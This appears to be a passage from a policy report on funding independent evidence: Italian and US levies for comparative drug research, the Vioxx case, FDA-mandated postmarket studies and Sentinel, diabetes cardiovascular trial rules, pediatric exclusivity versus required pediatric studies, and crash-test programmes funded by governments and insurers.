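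AIFA issued calls again in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and then none until 2023. The effects of the gap were still visible in 2025. AIFA's *Rapporto sulle attività 2025* (2026) records that AIFA-funded trials under way fell from 30 at the end of 2023 to 18 at the end of 2025. Projects funded since the programme began have led to 322 scientific publications. In 2025 the agency recovered €3.45 million from studies that had closed or had their budgets cut, money it can put towards new calls.

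The programme is now growing again. AIFA opened two calls in 2025, one for rare diseases with €17.8 million and one for antibiotic resistance and precision medicine with €20 million. The first drew 100 proposals and the second 107. In June 2026, AIFA (2026) announced that 19 proposals from the first call had won a total of €17.6 million, all from the extra two points. They received about €924,000 each on average, more than four times the average for the early rare-disease projects.

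All this is still small compared with commercial research. Only 43 of the 669 trials that AIFA authorised in 2024 were academic studies led by Italian institutions, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Tumori. Troppo pochi i centri in grado di promuovere la ricerca indipendente* (2026).

### A steadier base: the American insurance fee

The United States has a levy for comparative research too, but it charges health insurers and employers that insure their own staff. They pay a fixed annual amount for each person covered, which has risen from $1 in 2012 to a little under $4. Most of the money goes to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a non-profit body that Congress created in 2010 to fund comparisons between treatments. One of its trials, which aspirin makers had no commercial need to run, gave about 15,000 people with heart disease either a low or a standard dose of aspirin and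 found no significant difference in deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

The fee brings in several hundred million dollars a year fairly predictably, because the number of insured Americans changes much less from year to year than a marketing budget does. In 2019 Congress renewed it for ten years. Insurers also stand to benefit from the answers, since they pay for the treatments, whereas the drug companies that pay the Italian levy would often prefer not to know them.

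### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

| | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the tester and the question | Who controls publication | Does the tester's pay depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLHAT | Mostly taxpayers, with some help from Pfizer | A government institute | The researchers and the institute | No |
| RECOVERY | Taxpayers | University researchers, with public funders' approval | The researchers | No |
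| Italian levy | Drug companies | The regulator picks topics and winners; researchers propose the studies | The researchers, whose contracts require them to publish | No, but the last instalment depends on publication |
| US insurance fee | Insurers and employers | An institute whose board includes patients, doctors, insurers and drug makers | The institute, which must release findings within 90 days of receiving them | No |

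Drug companies must pay the Italian levy whether or not they like the research question, and they cannot withdraw their money when a trial goes against them. They can reduce what they pay only by promoting their products less. But the 23 rare-disease projects with no publication show that results can go unpublished even when the manufacturer does not control publication. Researchers lose interest, move jobs or run out of patients.

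All four funders also had the advantage that most of the drugs they wanted to test were already on sale. They could buy the drugs, and any doctor could legally prescribe them, so the funders did not need the manufacturer's permission. Money and an independent researcher would not have been enough to test a product that only its maker can supply.

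## Medicines after approval: surveillance and mandated studies

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An estimated 20 million Americans had taken it by then, according to Michigan Public's *Data* (2006). In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order drug makers to run safety studies of drugs already on sale, and required the agency to build its own system for searching patients' records for safety evidence.

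### What Merck and the FDA knew about Vioxx

In March 2000 Merck finished a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, as Merck had wanted to show, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. That was possible, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

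The FDA received these results in June 2000, and the warning was added to Vioxx's label in April 2002. In the meantime, Merck kept promoting the drug heavily, and neither Merck nor the FDA started a trial designed to measure the risk. Sales ended because of a finding from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, a possible new use. Of about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on a placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another clotting problem.

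Researchers who later pooled Merck's Vioxx trials concluded that the danger was visible by 2000, but outsiders lacked the data to see it. Merck called their methods unreliable and said it first saw a difference between the drug and a placebo in September 2004 (ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* reports both positions). The cardiologist Eric Topol blamed Merck and the regulator in *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

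Nobody was being paid to look for harm from Vioxx. Merck held most of the data, but the drug was bringing in $2.5 billion a year. The FDA could ask for another study but had no general power to require one. Health insurers had records of millions of patients, but an insurer that paid for an analysis would have shared the answer with all its competitors. When David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues analyzed the records of 1.4 million patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, they found a higher risk of serious heart disease with Vioxx. They presented the result a few weeks before Merck withdrew the drug.

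### The power to order a study

Before 2007, firms often promised the FDA in writing that they would run a study after approval. When a new law passed that year, firms still owed about 1,550 studies, which the agency calls its backlog. FDA staff went on to publish at least seventeen annual reviews of that backlog.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the FDA order studies to assess a drug's known serious risk, investigate signs of a serious risk, or look for an unexpected serious risk when other evidence suggests one could emerge. The FDA can order a study only if it finds that side-effect reports and its own records system will not answer the question. It can order a clinical trial, in which researchers assign the treatment, only if a less demanding study would not be enough.

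A firm that breaks its timetable without good cause violates the law. The FDA can fine it, but even if the firm ignores repeated notices, the law caps the total for one proceeding at $10 million, about what Vioxx earned in a day and a half.

### What side-effect reports miss

The FDA already received some evidence on drugs in everyday use through reports of suspected side effects, which doctors and patients may submit and manufacturers must pass on. The agency was handling about 6 million reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to animal food, in seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. In 2026 it began merging them into one, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*.

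Reports of suspected side effects are useful when the event is unusual. If a healthy 30-year-old's liver fails a week after starting a new drug, the doctor will probably suspect the drug. Vioxx caused heart attacks, and few doctors would think to report a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis because it would not seem unusual. The FDA also cannot use these reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, because it doesn't know how many cases went unreported and the reports don't include people who took the drug without harm.

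### How Sentinel works

The records system that Congress ordered is called Sentinel, and the FDA has run it at full scale since 2016. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes how it answers a question:

1. Insurers and health systems, such as Aetna, Humana and Kaiser Permanente, convert their records of diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays into a common format.
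2. The FDA asks a question, for example whether people who start one drug have more strokes than people who start another. The operations centre, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, sends each partner a program to answer it.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own data and returns only summary results. Individual patients' records stay where they are.
4. The centre combines the results into a report for the FDA, which publishes them.

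By April 2024, Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose records were still being updated, more than a third of the American population. If the two million users of the drug in the earlier example were spread evenly among insurers, about 75 of the 200 cases of liver failure it causes would appear in Sentinel.

One finding concerned beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that doctors also give to some children. FDA staff noticed a doctor's published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on one of them. A single report can't show how common a problem is, so they used Sentinel to measure how many children were taking the drugs and how often this happened. Based on those figures, side-effect reports and poison-centre data, the agency approved a new warning for the whole class.

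Since 2016 the FDA has completed 784 analyses, which have contributed to 12 label changes and one withdrawal, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a negotiation with industry. Those outcomes don't include reassurance, such as the 17 studies that helped the agency decide between 2022 and 2024 that it did not need to act. Other analyses helped it drop a rule requiring documented blood tests for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, which should make the drug easier to get.

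Sentinel has been less successful at finding dangers that nobody suspected. The FDA has run open-ended searches on eight products, comparing large numbers of diagnoses at once. Two produced alerts that staff thought worth pursuing, but they closed both after an initial review.

The larger limitation is that insurers collect these records to pay bills, so a claim may record that a patient had a scan but not what the scan found. By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged Sentinel's main system good enough to replace an ordered study for only 26 serious risks, involving 11 drugs.

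### Who pays for Sentinel

When the FDA uses Sentinel instead of ordering a study, the cost moves from one drug's maker to taxpayers and to all the firms that pay user fees. Industry negotiators said in December 2025 that they expected this to happen more often as the system matured. According to the FDA minutes, they said at the next meeting that fees should supplement public money rather than replace it.

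They had trouble checking this. They asked the FDA for Sentinel's total spending since 2018 and how much came from taxes and how much from fees, and the FDA referred them to the cost ceiling of a future contract. The published contracts give only upper limits. Harvard Medical School announced that a 2019 contract with Harvard Pilgrim allowed up to $220 million over five years, and the FDA later raised the limit to $275 million over six. That is at most $46 million a year, or about the cost of two or three typical pivotal trials.

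The FDA now wants to replace the network with Sentinel 3.0. FDA officials told industry in November 2025 that the data would sit on one government-owned platform, which FDA staff could search directly. Under the plan in FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), a single contractor would acquire and license the data. Direct access should make the agency faster and less dependent on outside analysts. But insurers joined a system that let them keep control of patients' records, and some may be less willing to hand them over.

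The old system is running on a temporary contract. HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026) lists it at up to $31.7 million over 18 months, ending by September 2027. The FDA awarded it to Harvard Pilgrim without competition to avoid a gap in service. The proposed user-fee agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep supporting Sentinel 3.0, according to Arnold & Porter, although the FDA had asked industry only for enough money to maintain the system.

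### The dispute over rosiglitazone

Sentinel cannot answer every question, because patients who take different drugs often differ in ways that billing records do not capture. The FDA needs randomised trials to assess some risks, and its largest effort to make firms pay for such trials began with a diabetes drug.

People with type 2 diabetes often take drugs for decades to lower their blood sugar. Until 2008, a firm could win approval for a new drug by showing that it lowered blood sugar. The firm did not have to show how the drug affected the heart, even though heart disease is the leading cause of death in these patients.

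In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. They found 43% more heart attacks among patients taking it. Many of their data came from a website where the company had to post its trial results under a legal settlement over a different drug, and the analysis might have been impossible without that settlement.

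Critics pointed out that few heart attacks had occurred in the trials, so the true increase in risk could have been anywhere from 3% to 98%. GlaxoSmithKline's own heart trial was unfinished, and its early results were inconclusive. The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk and 22 to 1 to leave it on the market. The agency severely restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after an independent re-examination of the company's trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. A large trial at the start could have spared patients and doctors much of this uncertainty.

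### The 2008 rule

In December 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs how to rule out an unacceptable risk to the heart. The guidance was formally a recommendation, but a firm that ignored it could not expect approval.

The test used the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Since any trial leaves some uncertainty, the FDA looked at the top of the 95% confidence interval:

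- At 1.8 or above, the firm needed more evidence before the FDA would approve the drug.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve it, but the firm then had to run a trial that brought the figure below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the firm generally needed no further heart trial.

These limits determined the size of the trials. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart and its maker wants a 90% chance of proving that the ratio is below the limit. With two equal groups, the number of events the trial needs is about 42 divided by the square of the limit's natural logarithm, which is about 120 for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. If 3% of patients have an event each year, reaching 610 events takes roughly 20,000 patient-years, or 6,800 people followed for three years.

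Firms enrolled more than 160,000 patients in cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs within about a decade, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* reports that these trials had, on average, more than five times as many patients as diabetes drug trials before 2008. Trials on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Robert Heine, who led diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly, said the requirement to run these trials might double the cost of developing a drug (Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy*). The requirement also applied to drugs already under review. Takeda had applied for approval of alogliptin before the guidance was final, and waited about five years in all.

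### A safety trial that found a benefit

Boehringer Ingelheim and Eli Lilly ran one of these trials, EMPA-REG OUTCOME, for their drug empagliflozin. They recruited 7,020 people with type 2 diabetes and existing cardiovascular disease, gave two-thirds of them the drug and the rest a placebo, and followed them for a median of 3.1 years. The results appeared in 2015:

| | Empagliflozin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
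| Cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal stroke | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Death from any cause | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 2.7% | 4.1% |

The risk ratio in the first row was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.99. The companies had needed an upper limit below 1.3, and this one was below 1. The drug prevented about one death for every 39 patients treated over the three years. In 2016 the FDA let the companies market the drug for preventing cardiovascular death, so a trial they had run to satisfy a regulator gave them a valuable new claim.

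The hypothetical maker in the first section saw a safety test mainly as a risk of losing $15 million. The makers of empagliflozin stood to gain much more than that from a trial, but they learned this only because they were ordered to run one. Other firms had less favorable results. The trial of saxagliptin, for example, found no increase in heart attacks but more hospital admissions for heart failure, and the FDA added a warning.

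### Why the FDA relaxed the rule

None of the trials found an increase in heart attacks or other harm from blocked arteries, as RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* notes. According to AJMC's *After FDA panel vote some see next generation of cardiovascular safety trials*, critics argued that the trials had become too expensive, discouraged new drugs and raised the price of existing ones. Nissen defended the trials and pointed out that they had also eased an earlier fear that one class of diabetes drug caused inflammation of the pancreas.

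In 2018, the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep a heart-safety requirement for type 2 diabetes drugs. In 2020, the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance that set the requirement and, in draft guidance, proposed longer pre-approval trials in a wider range of patients (Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*). The proposed minimum was 4,000 patient-years on the new drug.

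The case for relaxing the rule was reasonable, because after a dozen or so trials without the harm that prompted them, another is less likely to find it. But 4,000 patient-years is far short of the 20,000 or so needed to rule out a 30% increase, so a drug like the one Nissen feared could pass. The rule itself may also partly explain why the trials didn't find that harm, if firms dropped drugs they expected to fail.

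### How many ordered studies get finished

Diabetes firms completed their trials partly because the market was huge and each firm needed approval. Required studies of other drugs have a weaker record. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024, 30% of which were not on schedule.

The 70% figure makes firms' progress look better than it was, because more than half of the studies on schedule had not started and were not yet due to start. Studies ordered in fiscal 2018 are a better test, because firms had had six years to work on them. In that time, firms had completed 35% of them to the FDA's satisfaction and submitted final reports on another 6%. They were behind schedule on 24%. The FDA had released firms from another 20%, because the study was no longer feasible or useful or the firm had withdrawn its application.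 The rest were unfinished but on schedule.

Some of the delay is not the firms' fault. The FDA measures lateness against the original timetable, even when it has agreed to more time, and patients can be hard to recruit. Missing paperwork is harder to excuse. Firms owed 750 annual progress reports in fiscal 2024, and the FDA did not receive 101 of them that year.

Delay matters most for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The firm must then run a trial to confirm that patients do better. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 applications approved this way and found that 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, a trial was past its planned completion date.

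A firm with a drug on sale has little reason to hurry a mandated study, and recruitment gets harder once any doctor can prescribe the drug. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. American women could already get the drug and had little reason to risk a placebo, so its maker recruited most of the patients for the confirmatory trial in Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not get Makena off the market until 2023.

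In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required progress reports about every six months and made it easier to withdraw a drug whose trial fails. By September 2024, firms were behind on 19 of 113 open confirmatory studies, or 17%. The inspector general counted applications rather than studies, so this does not prove that the law has worked. But before approval is the right time to require a trial, because a firm is most willing to start one when it cannot sell the drug otherwise.

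### Who controls the evidence

The answers to the four questions differ between Sentinel and mandated studies. Taxes and pooled fees pay for Sentinel, and the FDA chooses the study questions and the contractor. It publishes the results and the computer code for its main comparisons, so other researchers can repeat the work. The contractor earns the same whatever it finds. But the FDA approved the drugs it is checking, and may be reluctant to find that it made a mistake.

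In a mandated study, the drug's maker pays and hires the researchers, while the FDA sets the question. *Imbalance in glycemic control between the treatment and placebo groups* examined 12 placebo-controlled heart trials of newer diabetes drugs published by the end of 2018, each sponsored by the drug's developer. The FDA accepted a placebo as the comparison, so firms did not have to test a new drug against a rival. The FDA limited the sponsors' influence by asking for an independent committee to decide what counted as a heart attack or stroke.

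Researchers' fees do not normally depend on the result, but the hope of being hired again matters, as it does in trials before approval. The sponsor has less control over publication than Merck had, because the 2007 law also required firms to post summary results of most drug trials on a public register. A firm that expects bad results can still delay them by running the study slowly.

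## Testing medicines in children: a reward and a requirement

For most of the twentieth century, doctors gave children medicines that companies had tested only in adults. FDA's *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision* (2001), a report to Congress, lists surveys from 1973 to 1994 in which 71% to 81% of drugs lacked adequate labelling for children. Doctors could scale down the adult dose by weight, but this is unreliable for some drugs. When companies later ran trials in children, about a third of the resulting label changes showed an important difference from adults in dose, safety or benefit (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, 2007).

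Children are a small market for most drugs, and trials in children tend to cost more per patient. A successful trial would add few sales, because doctors could already legally prescribe the drug to children. A bad result might reduce sales to adults too. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data on children, but very few new studies followed.

Congress then created a reward in 1997, giving companies six more months without generic competition if they complete the studies the FDA asks for. The FDA added a rule in 1998 that made some studies compulsory, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because the agency lacked the authority. Congress gave the agency that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. The FDA has run both the reward and the requirement since then, so their results are unusually easy to compare.

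### How the two work

The FDA offers the reward by sending a company a written request that sets out the disease, the number of studies, their design and how many children they need. The company can decline. If it does the work as described, the FDA adds six months to whatever patents and other market protection the drug still has, regardless of what the studies show. The extension covers every use of the drug, so most of its value usually comes from sales to adults.

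The requirement applies mainly when a company seeks approval for a new drug, or for a new use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking an old one. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt. The FDA often lets the company finish the studies after the drug goes on sale.

### What six months are worth

Li and colleagues estimated the reward for nine drugs whose makers had submitted studies between 2002 and 2004. The best-selling one treated acid reflux:

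1. Its annual sales, after discounts, were $3.81 billion.
2. About half of that covered the cost of making and selling the drug. The rest came to $1.33 billion a year after tax, or $667 million for six months.
3. The extra six months were more than three years away. At a discount rate of 8% a year, they were worth $515 million when the company submitted its studies.
4. The trials had cost $6.9 million after tax, so the company gained about $508 million, or 74 times what it had spent.

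The results for five of the nine drugs show how much the reward varied:

| Use of the drug | Annual sales | Cost of trials after tax | Net gain from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $3,811 million | $6.9 million | $508 million |
| Depression and anxiety | $2,147 million | $34.7 million | $242 million |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | $602 million | $30.1 million | $70 million |
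| High blood pressure | $302 million | $10.4 million | $41 million |
| Bacterial infection | $28 million | $13.2 million | −$8.9 million |

The reward rises with a drug's sales, but the cost of testing it in children does not.

These nine drugs sold more than was typical. Five had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the 59 drugs submitted in those years, whose median sales were about $181 million. Li and colleagues also counted all the profit from the six extra months as a gain, although a brand keeps some of its customers when generics arrive. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, assumed that generics replace 55% of a brand's use in their first six months. On that basis, the reflux drug's gain falls to about $276 million, and a drug with the median trial cost needs annual sales of roughly $110 million to break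 even. For many drugs in the programme, the extra six months probably earned the maker little.

Later studies still found large returns. Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that their makers had spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials with 20,240 children. The median net return was $176 million, or 6.8 times the investment. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* gives a range of $47 million to $404 million for the middle half of the drugs. For the four cancer drugs that Sarpatwari and colleagues examined, the trials cost an average of $39 million, and the extension brought in an average of $309 million in revenue, with a range of $42 million to $741 million. A government-supported non-profit network had run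 nine of the twelve trials.

### Who pays for the extra six months

The money comes from everyone who would otherwise have bought a cheaper generic, including patients, insurers and public health programmes. Many of the patients are older adults with no connection to the children in the trials.

In 2001 the FDA expected the reward to add less than half of one percent to the nation's drug bill, but warned that some patients, especially elderly and uninsured people, might feel it. The sums are large for individual programmes. Nelson and colleagues estimated that six-month extensions in just three classes of drug would cost Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, $430 million nationally, according to *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*

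*Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost to the public* (Love, Ress and Cassedy, 2023), a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, compares public spending on particular drugs with the size of their paediatric trials. For example, Medicare and Medicaid spent about $2 billion in 2021 on the bladder drug mirabegron, for which the FDA had requested studies of at least 50 children. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the two programmes would have spent much of that money anyway. A better guide is the extra spending caused by a delay about as long as a paediatric extension. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a seven-month delay to generic versions of the leukaemia drug imatinib, which was unrelated to children's trials, cost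 commercial insurers and Medicare about $1 billion.

None of this appears in the federal budget as research spending, so Congress never has to vote on the amount. Love and colleagues also point out that the FDA requests studies without first estimating what an extension will cost the public.

### What each produced

The reward got results quickly. In less than three years, the FDA asked for 332 studies, and companies completed more than 58 and earned extensions on 25 drugs. By the end of 2012, 189 drugs had earned the reward, and 173 of them had new information about children on their labels (Wharton, Murphy and colleagues, 2014, *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy*).

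After Congress restored it, the requirement led to more pediatric studies and label changes than the reward did. Of 273 studies that companies completed between September 2007 and June 2010, 151 came from the requirement alone, 51 from the reward alone and 71 from both, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports a similar split among 768 label changes between 2002 and 2019, with 63% from the requirement, 21% from the reward and 16% from both. Joseph (2017), in *Kid Tested, FDA Approved*, also concluded that requirements had done more than incentives to get drugs tested in children.

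The counts probably overstate the difference in value between the requirement and the reward. A new tablet or dosing schedule can trigger the requirement, and the resulting study may be modest. The FDA can use the reward to request studies of drugs that have been on sale for years, which the requirement rarely covers unless the company applies for something new. The overlap also suggests some waste, since a company could earn six extra months of exclusivity for a study it already had to do.

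Companies have been slow to complete the required studies. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed the compulsory studies of new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all. The label changed an average of 5.7 years after the drug's first approval when a study led to approval for children, and 8.3 years after when a study showed that the drug was unsafe or did not work in children. Only seven drugs were in the second group, so the difference may not mean much, but companies do have less reason to hurry when the results are unfavorable.

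Until 2026 the FDA could not fine a company for missing these deadlines. It could publish a letter of complaint or go to court to have the drug seized, which would have deprived adults of a medicine they were using. A law enacted on 3 February 2026 allows penalties if the company has shown a lack of due diligence. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026), a post on a food and drug law blog, suggests that a company could avoid the requirement because generic drugs are exempt. The company could win approval for a generic copy of its own drug, give up the original approval and keep selling the product under its brand name. Karst knows of no case in which the FDA has approved such a copy.

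The reward also gives a company little reason to run the trials early, because it collects its six months when the drug's protection runs out. The four cancer drugs in the study by Sarpatwari and colleagues had been on the market for between 11 and 13 years when their makers earned the reward.

### Drugs that neither reached

The FDA had identified the ten inadequately labelled drugs that doctors most often prescribed to children in 1994. Six had no patent or other protection left to extend, and by 2001 companies had studied none of those six under the programme. Old antibiotics had the same problem. Companies also had little incentive to study drugs in newborns. Researchers often have to finish trials in older children before they can design a safe trial for newborns, and by then the company has usually collected its reward.

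When a company declines a request to study a medicine in children, public funders have to fill the gap. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested, Government Approved* explains that the FDA can then ask for the research to go ahead with a grant from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health.

The requirement is not necessarily better than the reward for drugs with low sales. It imposes the same cost whether or not a drug makes money, and Karst argues that the studies can make a profitable drug worthless. A company can avoid the studies by withdrawing the drug, but then adults lose access to it too.

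### Paying for a finished study instead of a good result

The maker of the depression drug in the table ran eight trials in children and adolescents, which did not show that the drug worked. The FDA did not approve it for children, and the drug's label gained a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The company still earned the reward, worth an estimated $242 million. The FDA's advisers recommended such a warning for antidepressants after seeing data mostly from trials that companies had run to earn extensions. The reward had therefore led companies to produce safety evidence that damaged their own market. Wharton and colleagues found that trials had failed to establish a benefit in children for 78 of the 189 rewarded drugs, so such failures were not rare.

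Rewarding only good results would have given companies a reason to avoid such findings. The invented maker in the first section expected to lose $6 million by paying for a study that had to be public, so a reward of just over $6 million for finishing it would be enough to persuade the maker to go ahead. If only a good result earned the reward, the maker would have a four-in-five chance of collecting it, so it would need at least $7.5 million. A bad result would then cost it $22.5 million, including the lost reward, instead of $15 million, giving it a stronger motive to test too few children or to explain away a death. Bounties for software flaws have the opposite bias, because they pay only when someone finds a problem.

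Even when it is paid for completing the study, the company still has a financial interest in the result, because the original $15 million is still at stake. In the real programme, the reward would also shrink if the study revealed a danger that frightened adults away from the medicine.

A company rewarded for completing a study also has no reason to make it more informative than the FDA requested. Joseph found that many studies in children provided only weak evidence. The median trial submitted between 2002 and 2004 enrolled 116 children. If a drug seriously harms one child in a thousand, a trial in which all 116 take it has about an 11% chance of including at least one case.

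### Is the reward worth its price?

After decades of neglect, the reward led companies to run hundreds of studies without the FDA having to force them. The studies gave doctors information they had lacked when prescribing these drugs. Of the 59 drugs submitted between 2002 and 2004, 20 gained a new dose, a new safety warning or a statement that the drug did not work in children.

But the same evidence could have cost much less. Halving the extension to three months would be a crude way to save money, because it would mostly discourage companies from testing the drugs that already attract the least interest. By Li and colleagues' estimates, the reflux drug would still have gained $250 million, while the gain on the blood pressure drug would have fallen to $15 million. Sinha and colleagues suggested a fixed payment for each requested study, payable on completion. Companies would still be paid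 whatever the results, but the amount would no longer depend on adult sales. They would also be paid sooner, and the scheme could cover drugs whose patents have expired. The main obstacle is that Congress would have to fund the payments openly.

For new drugs, requiring studies in children now looks like better value than rewarding them, particularly if the FDA uses its new power to penalise delay. The case for paying is strongest for older drugs that the requirement rarely covers, but many of those have no market protection left to extend.

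### Money, questions and publication

The company pays for the trials under both the reward and the requirement. Under the reward, buyers of the drug later repay the company, often many times over, while under the requirement it has to recover the cost from its ordinary sales. In both cases, the FDA sets the questions the trials must answer, and the company normally chooses the researchers, whose fees do not depend on the result.

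Under both arrangements, some findings become public even if the company does not publish them. The drug's label must include the findings of compulsory studies, even unfavourable ones, and the FDA has posted summaries of its reviews of studies done for the reward. Full results have been harder to find. Of 253 studies that companies submitted for the reward in its early years, only 45% appeared in journals, according to Pharmaceutical Executive.

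## Crash tests paid for by insurers, taxpayers and motoring clubs

Car buyers in the United States and Europe can look up how well a new model protects people in a crash, because several organisations crash cars and publish the results. In the United States, taxpayers fund the government's New Car Assessment Program, and insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurance bodies back Euro NCAP, the European programme. All three testers can buy a car once it is on sale, so a carmaker cannot prevent a test by refusing to supply the car.

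### The legal minimum and the ratings

Every new car sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, and its maker certifies that it does. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), crashes only a limited number of cars to check. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how the government's ratings test was tougher than the legal one. The legal test crashed a car with belted dummies into a solid barrier at 30 miles per hour. The ratings test did the same at 35, with about 36% more energy. NHTSA then awarded one to five stars based on the forces on the dummies' heads and chests, though a car with only one star could still be sold.

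In Europe, a government authority has to approve a car model before anyone can sell it, but the standard is low. What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* puts the legal minimum at the equivalent of about one star out of five.

### Three ways to pay for a crash test

In fiscal 2004 the US programme spent $7.7 million on 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests, according to GAO. That averages about $64,000 a test, though a crash test costs more than a rollover test because it destroys the car. The year's programme cost less than half as much as a typical pivotal drug trial. The programme's ratings covered about 85% of new vehicles sold, partly because NHTSA carried them over for models that had changed little.

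Three insurance associations founded the IIHS in 1959 to support other people's safety work, and it became an independent research organisation about a decade later (IIHS, *Who we are*). It published its first crash ratings in 1995. It is now funded by more than 100 insurers, which write 94% of US private car liability premiums (IIHS, *Membership*). The institute spends tens of millions of dollars a year on crash tests and on research into roads and drivers.

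Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a model sponsors it, paying for its tests, its assessment and the publication of the result. The sponsor can be a Euro NCAP member, an outside organisation or the carmaker itself. An assessment uses up to four cars, so if each costs €35,000, the cars alone could cost €140,000.

| | US government programme | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
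|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the model | NHTSA, which favours likely big sellers and redesigned cars | The institute, which aims to cover most of the market | Whoever nominates it |
| Who writes the test | NHTSA, after public comment | The institute | Euro NCAP, after consulting carmakers |
| Where the car comes from | Dealers, or a leasing company for rollover tests | Dealers | Dealers, or a random pick from early production |
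| What carmakers pay for | Optional tests of models NHTSA did not pick, and their own tests of driver-assistance features | The car, if they ask for a test outside the institute's schedule | The whole assessment if they nominate the car, and any retest they request |

A carmaker that supplied its own test car could send a specially strengthened one. Euro NCAP therefore chooses how to obtain the cars, even when the maker is paying, and bases the main rating only on safety equipment that is standard across the range. If its inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, they require a new test at the maker's expense. If the maker refuses to pay, Euro NCAP can fund the test itself and publish what it found.

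### Why insurers pay for evidence that everyone can use

Insurers pay when their customers crash, so safer cars save them money. They don't sell cars, so they lose nothing when a car does badly in a test, and they benefit if the poor rating sends buyers to a safer model.

The institute publishes its ratings free, though, so each insurer still has a reason to let the others pay. This problem is easier to overcome because the four largest insurers write more than half of American private car premiums, and because insurers already had associations through which to share the cost.

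Suppose the research costs $30 million a year and cuts claims by $200 million. An insurer with a fifth of the market saves $40 million, so it would gain even if it paid for all the research. An insurer with 1% of the market saves only $2 million and would never pay the full $30 million, but its proportional share is just $300,000. It would still do slightly better by leaving, and IIHS evidently worries about this. The institute's strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 includes better monitoring of how much each member uses its services, to help it retain members.

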